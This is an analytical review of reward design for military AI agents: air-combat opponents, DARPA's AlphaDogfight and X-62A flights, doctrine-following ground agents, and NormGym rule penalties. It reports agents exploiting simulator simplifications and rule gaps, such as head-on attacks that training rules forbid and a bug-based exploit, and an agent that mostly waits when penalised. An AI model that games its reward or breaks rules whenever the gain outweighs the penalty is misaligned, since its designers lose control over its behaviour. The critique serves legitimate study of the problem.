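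| Blue's behaviour | Win or lose | Hand-designed mix | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, never evades | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Fires only from close range | 0.645 | 0.610 | 0.723 |
| Evades missiles | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.683 |
| Switches between these | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Mean | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.715 |

The kill-probability reward did best in every scenario. Its mean advantage over win-or-lose was 8 percentage points, which Toubman reports as a 12.6 per cent improvement. Individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.15, but each reward function had 600 runs, so the means are accurate to about 0.01. Chance therefore does not explain the gap. The advantage appeared only after 40 to 80 fights. The small difference between the mix and win-or-lose was not statistically significant.

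Toubman reasons that the missile and time terms must have made the mix fail, because the other three quarters of it is the same as the win-or-lose reward. He adds that a different weighting of the terms might have worked better. The formula for adjusting the rules' weights suggests a more specific cause, which he does not discuss. Every defeat earns between 0 and 0.25 under the mix, and the formula subtracts 25 for any reward of 0.25 or less. A team that blue shoots down at once therefore receives the same penalty as one that fires all eight missiles and holds out for ten minutes before losing. The mix was designed to give extra information about defeats, but that information does not affect the rules' weights.

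The mix affects victories mainly by making them count for less. Any victory adds 50 to the weights under win-or-lose, while a victory that takes five minutes and four missiles earns 0.87 under the mix and adds about 37. The agents were in effect learning from a win-or-lose reward that encouraged wins less if they were slow or used many missiles.

Even without the cap, the mix would not always favour the team that wins most often. Suppose one set of tactics wins 70 per cent of fights, and each fight takes two minutes and one missile. Another wins 75 per cent but takes eight minutes and all eight missiles. The expected reward is 0.68 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so a perfect learner would choose the first, even though it wins less often. An air force might agree with that choice, since missiles are expensive. But Toubman compared the reward functions only by win rate, so his results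 would not show whether the mix taught the agents to save missiles.

The cap also makes the success of the kill-probability reward harder to interpret. Under win-or-lose, a script that wins 40 per cent of its fights gains 50 four times in ten and loses 25 six times in ten. It gains 5 on average, so the program strengthens a script that usually loses. If the same script earns a steady 0.4 under the kill-probability reward, it loses 10 each time. To break even, a script needs a one-in-three chance of winning under win-or-lose and a one-in-two chance under a steady kill-probability reward. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from this stricter standard rather than from the reduction in noise. Repeating the experiment without the cap would separate the two effects. Toubman writes that three reward functions are too few for accurate conclusions about sparseness and stability.

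### Hand-set weights in other air-combat research

Toubman's mix belongs to a common type. Air-combat researchers often add up several measures of success and choose the weights themselves. One example that he reviews, from Yao and colleagues in 2015, is

R = 0.7 × outcome + 0.2 × safety + 0.1 × accuracy

The outcome is 1 for a win, one third for a draw and 0 for a loss. Safety is the share of the fight during which no enemy radar or missile is tracking the aircraft, and accuracy is the share of its missiles that hit. This is a fitness function, which an evolutionary algorithm uses to select among candidate policies, but Toubman notes that it would also serve as a reward.

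The weights determine how much risk the agent will take. An aircraft that stays away from the enemy and always draws scores 0.7 × ⅓ + 0.2 = 0.43, assuming it earns nothing for accuracy because it never fires. If it fights instead, and is safe half the time and hits with half its missiles, it scores 0.7 times its chance of winning plus 0.15. Fighting therefore scores higher only if that chance is above about 40 per cent. A commander might want a different threshold, for instance when defending a city, but nothing in the formula shows that anyone chose this one deliberately. Toubman's own objection is that the safety term penalises a fighter for accepting danger for a while so that its partner can get a clear shot.

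Rewards given at every step of the fight can cause other problems. Leuenberger and Wiering (2018), whom Toubman also reviews, trained an agent for gun combat. It received 5 points for each bullet that hit, lost 25 if the opponent destroyed it, and received up to 0.1 points per time step for altitude, to teach it to stay in the air. The five hits needed to destroy the opponent earn 25 points, and without discounting, an agent could earn the same by cruising at maximum altitude for 250 steps. Whether training would favor cruising depends on the length of a fight and the discount factor. In a third example, Ma and colleagues (2014) rewarded the agent at every step for a good position relative to the opponent, and most highly for being directly behind it. Toubman warns that, depending on the discount factor, such an agent may never learn to give up a good position briefly, for example by making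 a defensive turn before a shot.

The kill-probability reward does not use weights of this kind, because it scores each missile based on its chance of ending the fight. It relies instead on numbers from the simulator.

### The missile model behind the best reward

In LWACS, the kill probability depends only on how far the missile has flown, not on how fast the target is moving or how hard it is turning when the missile arrives. The probability is 1 up to 50 kilometres, although Toubman acknowledges that real air-to-air missiles are never completely reliable. It falls to 0.9 at 63 kilometres and 0.1 at 71, and reaches 0 at 80.

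An agent trained on this curve has no reason to prefer a missile flight of 20 kilometres to one of 50, since both earn the full score. Where the curve is steep, small errors matter a great deal. If the real drop came 4 kilometres earlier, the agent would have learned to take a shot that the simulator scores at 0.9 but that would succeed only half the time.

The win-or-lose reward has the same weakness, because the simulator uses the same curve to decide which missiles hit. The gain from 0.635 to 0.715 shows that the agents learned to win more often in LWACS, but not that their tactics would work with real missiles. But Toubman wanted the opponents only for training, and he later tested whether experienced pilots would accept what his method produced.

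### How F-16 instructors rated the learned opponents

The agents were meant to give trainees useful practice. They learned to win, but in preliminary tests their scripts made aircraft appear erratic and indecisive. A red fighter attacking one blue aircraft while under attack from another would switch rapidly between attack and defence. Toubman writes that this may have been quite effective in automated fights, but that it was too unlike human behaviour to use against real pilots.

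Toubman tried to fix this by changing the form of the policy rather than the reward. He used a finite-state machine, in which an aircraft is in one mode at a time and changes mode only under set conditions. He took four opponents that professionals had written in this form, each a team of four aircraft, and split them into their parts. He then added variants of the parts, such as a left turn where the original turned right, and let dynamic scripting recombine them into four new teams. The new teams trained with the win-or-lose reward because he could not get the kill-probability reward to work in the simulator used for this study. The ratings therefore do not apply to the reward function that had performed best.

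Sixteen serving F-16 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force and one former pilot flew against the opponents in groups of four, without knowing which ones a program had produced. Five serving weapons instructors from another base then watched recordings of the fights and filled in a nine-item questionnaire. They rated how often the opponents did something for eight items, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), and how strongly they agreed that the opponents had tested the pilots' skills for the ninth. Toubman developed the questionnaire with former instructor pilots. They first tried to define objective signs of good and bad behaviour but found none satisfactory, so the questionnaire relies on the weapons instructors' judgment.

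To compare the ratings, Toubman used equivalence testing. In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that two groups have the same average and looks for evidence that they differ. Finding none doesn't show that the groups are alike, because there may be too few ratings to tell. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead chooses a margin δ (delta), below which a difference counts as negligible, and assumes that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. One test is used to rule out that the learned opponents score lower by δ or more, and a second to rule out that they score higher by δ or more. If both succeed, the groups count as equivalent. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −δ and δ.

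| What the opponents did | Expert-written | Learned | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | 0.80 | equivalent |
| Forced them to change their rules for firing | 2.07 | 2.33 | 0.94 | equivalent |
| Came close enough to affect their tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | 1.00 | different |
| Threatened them while they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.80 | undecided |
| Reacted to their positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | 0.59 | equivalent |
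| Reacted to the reach of their missiles | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.73 | different |
| Moved realistically | 3.82 | 3.70 | 0.70 | equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | 0.68 | equivalent |
| Tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | 0.60 | equivalent |

The learned opponents scored 0.10 higher on intelligence, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.45, which is within the margin of 0.68. On the item about coming close, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.25, beyond the margin of 1.00, and an ordinary test showed a difference. Six of the nine items passed. The learned opponents scored higher on the two items that differed, which Toubman takes as a sign that they were more challenging. He concludes that they are valid for training "to a moderate extent".

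The result depends heavily on the margin, and here the method has a weakness. Ideally, δ is the smallest difference that would matter to training. Toubman had no earlier study to base this on, so he used a general formula:

δ = 4.58 × s / √n

where *s* is the spread of the ratings and *n* the number of ratings per group, about 26. (The thesis prints the formula without the square root, but the margins in its results match only with it.) The margin therefore grows when there are fewer ratings. With four ratings per group and a typical spread, it would be about 1.7 points on a five-point scale, and opponents who behaved quite differently could pass as equivalent.

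The standard error of the difference also shrinks with √n, so the margin is always about 3.2 standard errors wide. An item passes whenever the groups differ by less than roughly 1.5 standard errors, however many ratings there are. This is nearly the same as running an ordinary test and accepting any p-value above about 0.13, the kind of argument equivalence testing is meant to replace. The six passes show that about 50 ratings per item revealed no clear difference, but they are weaker evidence that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

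Similar ratings were also likely from the start, because the learned opponents were made from the experts' own building blocks and variants of them. An agent free to choose any manoeuvre might have done much worse. The expert-written opponents also didn't set a very high standard. Both groups scored just under 3 for intelligence, which means the instructors thought they behaved intelligently only "sometimes".

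A study of this kind measures only face validity, and some of the questions were hard to answer even on that basis. Several instructors said they could not judge whether the aircraft moved realistically, and that question received the fewest answers. Agreement among the instructors was moderate. One found some of the learned manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no tactical advantage. The instructors also compared the opponents with their own idea of an enemy pilot, which may not match the pilots of a particular air force.

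Above all, the ratings do not show whether pilots learn more. Toubman considered measuring how much pilots improved after training against each type of opponent, but dropped the idea because it required choosing a suitable task, a measure of performance and a training schedule. In his conclusions, he calls kill probability a proxy for training value and recommends studying how an opponent's behaviour affects what trainees learn, so that a reward function could include that effect.

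### The US Air Force's trials

The US Air Force met the same problem on a larger scale. Its research laboratory ran the Not So Grand Challenge, in which eight companies led by the contractor Aptima developed AI pilots as training opponents. The laboratory wanted AI opponents because expert human ones are scarce and proficient trainees can outwit a fixed script. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training* reports the results after two years. Seven AI pilots flew more than 70 scenarios, which differed in starting positions, weapons, fuel and other constraints. The evaluators scored them on 11 measures, including kills against losses, time spent within range of enemy weapons, fuel use, and fratricide, which LWACS had made impossible.

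The AI pilots varied in their tactical skills, and each did well in some scenarios and badly in others. This is a reason to be cautious about Toubman's experiment, which used four scenarios and a single measure.

The trials still measured fighting ability, not teaching ability. *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots* (Freeman, Watz and Bennett, 2019) describes a system that automatically scores AI pilots flying against computer-controlled blue aircraft. No trainee took part, so the scores could not show whether anyone would learn from these opponents. Aptima acknowledges that the companies designed their agents to win, not specifically for training. An opponent that always wins, the aim in contests such as DARPA's AlphaDogfight, may teach a novice little.

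Aptima proposed keeping all the agents and having an automated "librarian" pick one as the opponent for each trainee and scenario. The simplest version would choose the agent with the best results in that scenario, which again selects for winning. A second version would use experts' predictions of which agent would improve a given skill. The most elaborate would choose the next agent and scenario based on the trainee's performance. Only this version would learn from how trainees actually progress. Aptima later announced in *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* that it would build the librarian. It therefore has a commercial interest in presenting uneven performance as an advantage, although the argument for matching opponents to trainees is reasonable.

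A talk listed in ITEC's *Advancing air combat training, innovations in virtual simulation and red agent development* (2025), a military training conference programme, has since reported successful tests of red agents against human-controlled aircraft. The summary does not mention any measurement of what the pilots learned.

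## AI dogfighting from simulator to aircraft

Toubman's learned opponents existed only in software, so nobody could compare their tactics with a real fight. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16s. The winner relied on an attack that the Air Force forbids in training. In 2023 DARPA had such agents fly a real F-16 against human pilots. By official accounts, the AI-flown aircraft never broke the norms of safe flight.

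### The contest and its simulator

The AlphaDogfight Trials ran from September 2019 to August 2020 as the first step of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme to build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams, from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, wrote agents for dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena, which its engineers describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The open-source flight model JSBSim computed how each F-16 responded to stick, rudder and throttle.

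The gun was much cruder than the aircraft. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account of Lockheed Martin's entry, explain that the agents did not really fire. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

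(3000 − d) / 2500

The damage formula gives 1 at a range of 500 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. It does not depend on the direction of attack, so a second of aiming from in front did as much damage as a second from behind at the same range. A fighter lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. A fight still undecided after five minutes was a draw.

### Self-play, a curriculum and shaped rewards

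APL also trained agents for the teams to practise against. Its training software, the Coliseum, kept a store of earlier agents, and the newest agent learned by fighting them. Once that agent won often enough, the software added a copy of it to the store and training continued. The Coliseum selected opponents with higher Elo ratings more often. These ratings, devised for chess, are based on past results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A lead of 200 points predicts about three wins in four.

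The contest produced a score only at the end of a fight, which made the reward sparse. APL's engineers knew that reward shaping would help, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They also object that shaping builds part of the solution into the reward and so limits what the agent can discover. They preferred a curriculum, in which the agent starts with an easier version of the task and moves closer to the real one each time it reaches a set win rate. For example, an agent might begin just behind a target that flies straight and later face one that turns. A curriculum can change the training tasks without changing the goal. However, if the final score omits something that matters, the agent will learn to omit it too.

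Lockheed's team relied on shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, probably because its agents discounted future rewards so steeply. They chose an action 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward five seconds away counted for 8 per cent of its value, and a kill 30 seconds away for less than a millionth. Without intermediate rewards, an agent at the start of a fight would have had almost no signal about which turn was better.

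The team trained three agents with different rewards, plus a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. The "control zone" agent learned to get behind its opponent and stay there. The other two were "shooters", rewarded mainly for pointing at the opponent. The table shows the reward the position formulas give at each step, before any points for gun hits.

| Position | Control-zone agent | Shooters |
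|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| Flying directly apart | 0 | −1 |
| Opponent behind, pointing at the agent | −1 | −1 |

The control-zone agent's reward function scores a head-on pass as badly as having an enemy on its tail, while the shooters' reward function scores it as highly as being on the enemy's tail. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. A single change to the reward function thus determined whether an agent would seek or avoid a head-on pass. None of these rewards is a change in potential, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that they leave the optimal policy unchanged. As a safeguard, the team rewarded the fourth agent mostly for gun hits, using a formula similar to the contest's own damage formula.

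Which of the three agents did best depended on the opponent and the starting positions, which a single Elo rating cannot show. Results also depended on the hardware. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. Over thousands of steps, these differences grew enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The team suspected rounding in the hardware and dealt with it by cutting the numbers to fewer decimal places. Reproducing a single simulated fight therefore requires knowing what hardware it ran on as well as which agent flew.

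### Head-on attacks and the training rules

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020. Its agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4, then won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. DeMay and colleagues attribute the agent's success against Lockheed to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks, and its success against Banger to quick kills at the merge, when two fighters first pass each other. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), the agent flew straight at its opponents and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

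The damage formula explains why head-on attacks worked. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles an hour cross the firing zone in about 1.4 seconds. An aircraft that keeps its aim throughout does 0.71 units of damage, as much as 0.71 seconds of fire at the closest range. Its opponent can do the same, so the result depends on which aircraft aims better. At 1,000 feet, the nose has to point within about 17 feet of the centre of the other aircraft. A program that receives the opponent's exact position at every step is well suited to aiming that precisely.

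The Air Force forbids head-on gun attacks in training. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), issued six weeks before the final, requires pilots to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect within 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is directly head-on. The contest's firing zone ended at 3,000 feet, so every head-on gun attack in it would have broken this rule. The rules also require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in most air-to-air training, and Heron's closest passes would have broken that limit too. Their minimum altitude for unlimited manoeuvring is 5,000 feet, compared with 1,000 feet in the contest.

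The rules do let fighters meet head-on and prescribe how they should pass each other, so the Center for Public Integrity overstates them in writing that pilots normally may not "directly face off". They also apply only to training, and commanders can waive them. In war a pilot may take a head-on gun shot, although debris from a target destroyed at close range can wreck the attacker's engine.

The contest rules allowed the attack. Pope and colleagues list running out of health and flying too low as ways to lose, but not colliding. An agent within 500 feet of its opponent did no damage but received no penalty. Heron's agent therefore broke no contest rule, and its attack was not reward hacking if the aim was simply to win. But DARPA wanted to show fighter pilots that an agent could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the turns by which one aircraft gains a position behind another. The score rewarded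 damage, and Heron's agent could do most of its damage before much manoeuvring began. Banger flew much as F-16 pilots are trained to fly, and their training rules forbid practising such a shot.

### How far the 5–0 result reaches

A pilot with a 45 per cent chance of winning each fight would still lose five in a row about one time in 20, so the score alone is weak evidence that the agent was better. Luck is an unlikely explanation, however, because Banger never fired a shot, even though he had watched the earlier rounds and prepared evasive manoeuvres. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0. In the last fight Banger changed tactics and survived the first passes, which suggests that human pilots might have found better tactics with more practice.

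Heron's agent had far more practice. According to *AI Versus Ace*, it had flown 4 billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of experience. The two numbers can't both be right, because each fight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. The 4 billion figure is probably the number of simulation steps.

More importantly, the contest included little of air combat, with only one opponent, armed with a gun and no missiles. The Next Web quoted Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, as saying that dogfighting is so bound by rules that humans had no chance. She added that she would be impressed when an AI could reliably tell combatants from non-combatants. The contest could not test that, because the only other aircraft was always the enemy.

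The agents also received the opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining health from the simulator at every step, without sensor error. APL tried to give Banger matching information through his headset, including a range gauge and health bars, but he had to read it while keeping his opponent in view. Heron's representative, Bell, acknowledged that the way the contest was run put the human pilot at a disadvantage, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

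Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, raised another doubt, saying that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, and that he had seen "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights. He was describing a possible simulator exploit. A clear example from game research is Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiments, in which agents exploited a bug to freeze the plane.

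Heron's tactic is harder to classify. Real fighters can attack head-on, so it does not depend on a bug in the same way, but its success rate probably owed a good deal to the simulator's simplifications. Real shells take time to arrive and scatter on the way, wreckage is dangerous, and sensors make errors. A 20-foot error in the opponent's measured position would spoil the aim at 1,000 feet. APL could have measured this dependence by replaying the final with sensor noise and a penalty for near-collisions. If Heron's lead had disappeared, the tactic would have been largely an exploit. In DARPA's announcement, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek is more cautious than the title, saying that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment".

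### From simulation to the X-62A

ACE next moved to the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has converted into a test aircraft. In December 2022, APL, the company Shield AI, and two of the AlphaDogfight contestants, EpiSci and PhysicsAI, flew their agents on it. The programme had planned to test on small drones first but skipped that stage, which saved at least a year, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons in these first flights were still simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the programme manager, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation results. DARPA did not say what the differences were or how large.

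Hefron said that agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Nothing in their training discouraged agents from making turns that would damage a real F-16, and any win that depended on such a turn would not carry over to the aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live flights.

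In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that it began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. Kohler counts 21 test flights in all, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights took place before the dogfights began.

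Officials told reporters that the agents "performed well in general" but withheld the win–loss record on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the tests were for, a fair point for a programme about safety and trust. But outsiders can't tell how much fighting skill carried over from simulator to aircraft without the record, which would be the most direct measure of it.

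The flights also kept the simulator's most generous assumption, that the agent did not have to find its opponent with sensors. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the agent on the X-62A received the data it needed from the opposing aircraft, as fewer than 100 numbers rather than a stream of sensor readings. Search, an Air Force test pilot, lists problems that real sensors would add: radar warning receivers raise false alarms, infrared cameras lose a target that has little contrast with the sky, and navigation drifts when an enemy jams GPS. The 2023 flights therefore showed that learned agents could control a real aircraft in flight, but not that they could fight an opponent who was trying to avoid detection.

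### What kept the aircraft within the rules

According to Breaking Defense, DARPA claims in a video about the flights that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Safety pilots in the cockpit could switch the AI off, but Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. Hefron said the same of the earlier flights, and no public account contradicts these statements.

It is less clear which norms the claim covers. The edition of the U.S. Air Force training rules then in force, *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), kept both the 500-foot separation and the ban on head-on gun attacks within 9,000 feet. A closest approach of 2,000 feet satisfies the separation rule. Officials have not said whether the agents took simulated gun shots as they came nose to nose, so it is unclear whether the flights complied with the ban. The agents could have stopped shooting at 9,000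 feet or flown under a waiver, or the claim in the video may cover only the separation of aircraft.

A clean record also does not show that the agents had learned to follow rules. According to Breaking Defense, the team added safety algorithms for the AI pilot and other fail-safes. The F-16's own computer also stood between the agent and the control surfaces. Search explains that an F-16 pilot in effect sends requests to the flight control system, and ACE's agents used the same stick, rudder and throttle. Training must have contributed something, since the agents practised under set rules of engagement and Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that they flew only after simulations showed them to be routinely safe. But an agent that trains with a limiter switched on may learn to rely on it, because it gains nothing by staying inside the limit on its own unless each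 intervention reduces its reward.

To separate the two influences, an outsider would need a record of how often the safety software overruled the agent and a set of simulated fights with that software turned off. The public accounts include neither. This evidence is important for anyone who wants to use the same agents in a wargame, because without the limits the agents might go back to fighting as Heron's did. The people in the cockpit hardly need it as long as the combined system is safe.

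The number of flights also limits what the safety record can show. If an unchanged system completes 21 flights without an intervention, its true intervention rate could still be as high as 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. This system's code changed by roughly 5,000 lines per flight on average, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Valpiani said there was still no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, partly because the system's reasoning can be opaque.

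### Flights since 2024

In another dogfight demonstration in May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight was a strong public statement of confidence, but it added little to the technical evidence.

Later tests addressed some of the earlier gaps. *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (The Aviationist, 2025) describes a planned upgrade to give the aircraft advanced radar and other sensors. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026, agents on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. The agents used live data from an infrared sensor, so they no longer depended on a target that reported its own position. However,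 an intercept is simpler than a dogfight, so these results do not show how an agent would cope with poor sensor data in a turning fight.

A second set of tests that month tried out improved safety rules, designed to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users (Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The same tests put a third party's agent on the aircraft. Limits outside the agent are useful here because they can apply to any agent, whatever reward its makers used. However, they can enforce only what someone has written down, so the ban on head-on gun attacks would have to be added as a separate limit.

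In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, in which the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The aircraft belongs to a small fleet that will serve DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which focuses on fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. AlphaDogfight involved only a single opponent within visual range. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning research on combat beyond visual range still mostly studies one aircraft against one. It also argues that the more closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match real ones, the more of an agent's learning will carry over to real aircraft. Sensors and missiles, which AlphaDogfight left out, matter more at longer range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier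 general managing the programme at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war and whether it could be trusted.

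## Ground-combat agents and military doctrine

The limits on the X-62A were mostly numbers, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, which software can check continuously. Ground forces also follow doctrine, the principles and standard methods by which an army fights, and much of it is harder to express as numbers. A battalion may have orders to approach unseen, or to win without heavy losses. Researchers at Airbus and in the German armed forces have tried to give a learning agent such directions in words. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School found a more basic problem in the simulation Atlatl, where learning agents lose to a simple script once the battle gets larger.

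### A battalion that takes its objective in words

*Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2023) describes ReLeGSim, a turn-based simulation of battalion combat. One side attacks an area and the other has to hold it until the game ends. Each side has up to ten companies, usually eight tank and two reconnaissance, and either a person or an agent can command them.

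The agent gives orders in short sentences built from 22 words and symbols: the ten digits, the verbs "attack", "move" and "observe", labels for friendly and enemy units, the coordinates x and y, three kinds of fire support and two punctuation marks. One message of about 40 words and symbols can hold several orders. The vocabulary is small because unused words made training very slow in early trials. A parser passes each order to rules, hand-written by experts, that carry it out. The agent therefore chooses which company attacks what, and the rules determine how the company attacks. If those rules follow doctrine, the companies will follow it when carrying out orders, even if the agent has learned nothing about it.

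Most strings of these words make no sense, so the software blocks them, a technique called action masking. It rules out, for example, two verbs in a row and orders to companies that the enemy has already destroyed. The masking here does not enforce doctrine, so it would allow an order to attack without any reconnaissance.

A human operator types an objective, which the agent receives along with the map and tables of the forces. The operator can change the objective during the game, for instance from moving unseen to destroying all enemy forces. During training, the reward function changes with the objective. The agent starts with one fixed objective and some auxiliary rewards, and later gets random combinations of objectives, each with its own weight in the total reward. One billion simulation steps took seven days on a single server with two graphics cards. Möbius and colleagues do not publish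 the reward formulas or the weights, so outsiders can't check them for the kind of fault visible in Toubman's formulas.

The published comparison used three priorities, each stated in words. To earn its reward, the network only has to tell the three phrases apart, which requires less understanding than an objective in words suggests. The results do not show that it could follow an instruction it had not trained on. Möbius and colleagues leave a larger vocabulary and more flexible objectives to future work.

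### How thoroughly the team tested it

The evidence that the agent follows its objective is one pair of screenshots of the same trained network under different orders. In one, the agent tries to attack as quickly as possible while still trying to win, and in the other it tries to minimise its own losses, which Möbius and colleagues say is the better strategy in most cases. The companies move differently in the two screenshots, but the paper doesn't report the average time to the objective or the average losses under either order. The team could have produced both averages with its decision-support tool, which can run a scenario many times with different objectives and add up the results.

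The other result is a graph of win rates during training. An agent with three priorities learned more slowly at first than an agent with one, then overtook it. The team attributes this to the wider range of tactics that the three-priority agent had to try. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so luck could also explain the difference. Win rates also don't measure obedience, because an agent can win while ignoring an order to spare its own companies.

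The study included no count of doctrine breaches. The paper's title mentions incorporating doctrines, but its more cautious abstract describes groundwork that will help agents uphold them "in the future".

### Why trained units act unrealistically

Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that training may cover only part of the behaviour that real units show, or favour certain tactics, and that the agent will then have the same gaps or biases. Limits on what units may do also restrict what the agent can try, so it may never discover a sensible tactic. Blocking actions is meant to make agents behave properly, but every block also narrows the search for tactics.

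Their remaining explanation is the reward function. If units earn points for eliminating enemies but none for avoiding casualties or completing objectives, they may put killing first. Suppose an agent commands a battalion with orders to take a bridge guarded by one enemy company while three other companies withdraw, and it has time either to take the bridge or to pursue the three. At 10 points for each company destroyed, taking the bridge earns 10 points and the pursuit earns 30, so the agent chooses the pursuit. A 15-point bonus for taking the bridge would not change its choice, because the total would still be only 25. More training would not help either, because it would make the agent better at pursuit.

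### Penalties and what they guarantee

A designer who wants an agent to follow a rule can deduct points for each breach, count breaches separately, remove the forbidden action from the agent's options, or build the simulator so that the breach cannot happen.

Deducting points is the most common method. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a non-military test environment with a reward function simple enough to check by hand. The agent is a newcomer to a simulated café or post office and has to reach two goals in turn while following an unwritten local rule, such as leaving only by the left door. It gains 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each breach of the rule. If collisions are ignored, one breach cancels the reward for both goals and outweighs the most the agent could save by finishing early, which is 10 points over a full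 game of 100 steps. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising its reward never has an incentive to choose a path that breaks the rule over a compliant path "that reaches the same goals".

Those last words limit the guarantee a good deal, as some example plans show.

| Plan | Goals | Steps | Breaches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant detour to both goals | 2 | 60 | 0 | 14 |
| Compliant route to one goal, then waiting | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
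| Short cut to both goals | 2 | 20 | 1 | −2 |
| Waiting throughout | 0 | 100 | 0 | −10 |

If the detour exists, keeping the rule scores 16 points more than breaking it. If the agent can lawfully reach only one goal, keeping the rule still scores higher, but only by 2. If it can lawfully reach neither, breaking the rule scores 8 points more than waiting. As in the toy drone calculation, a large enough gain outweighs the penalty. If a battalion's objective is worth 100 points and the only road to it runs through a protected village, a penalty of 20 won't keep the agent out of the village. NormGym's own tests never require the agent to break a rule to reach its goal, since a planning program that knew the rules completed every test without a breach.

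Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the best possible policy, not the one that training finds. Li and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learner for each of 50 rules, with and without the penalties. Without penalties, one version of the learner reached both goals in all 150 test games on the familiar layout but kept the rule in only 10. With penalties, it reached both goals and kept the rule in 12 games, while its overall task success fell from 100 per cent to 10.7 per cent. It spent about 55 per cent of its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the games it only waited. The team removed the collision penalty and the other penalty together, so the experiment does not show which one caused the waiting. Adding a reward for moving towards the goal raised task success to 39 per cent, but the learner reached both goals without breaking the rule in only 13 games.

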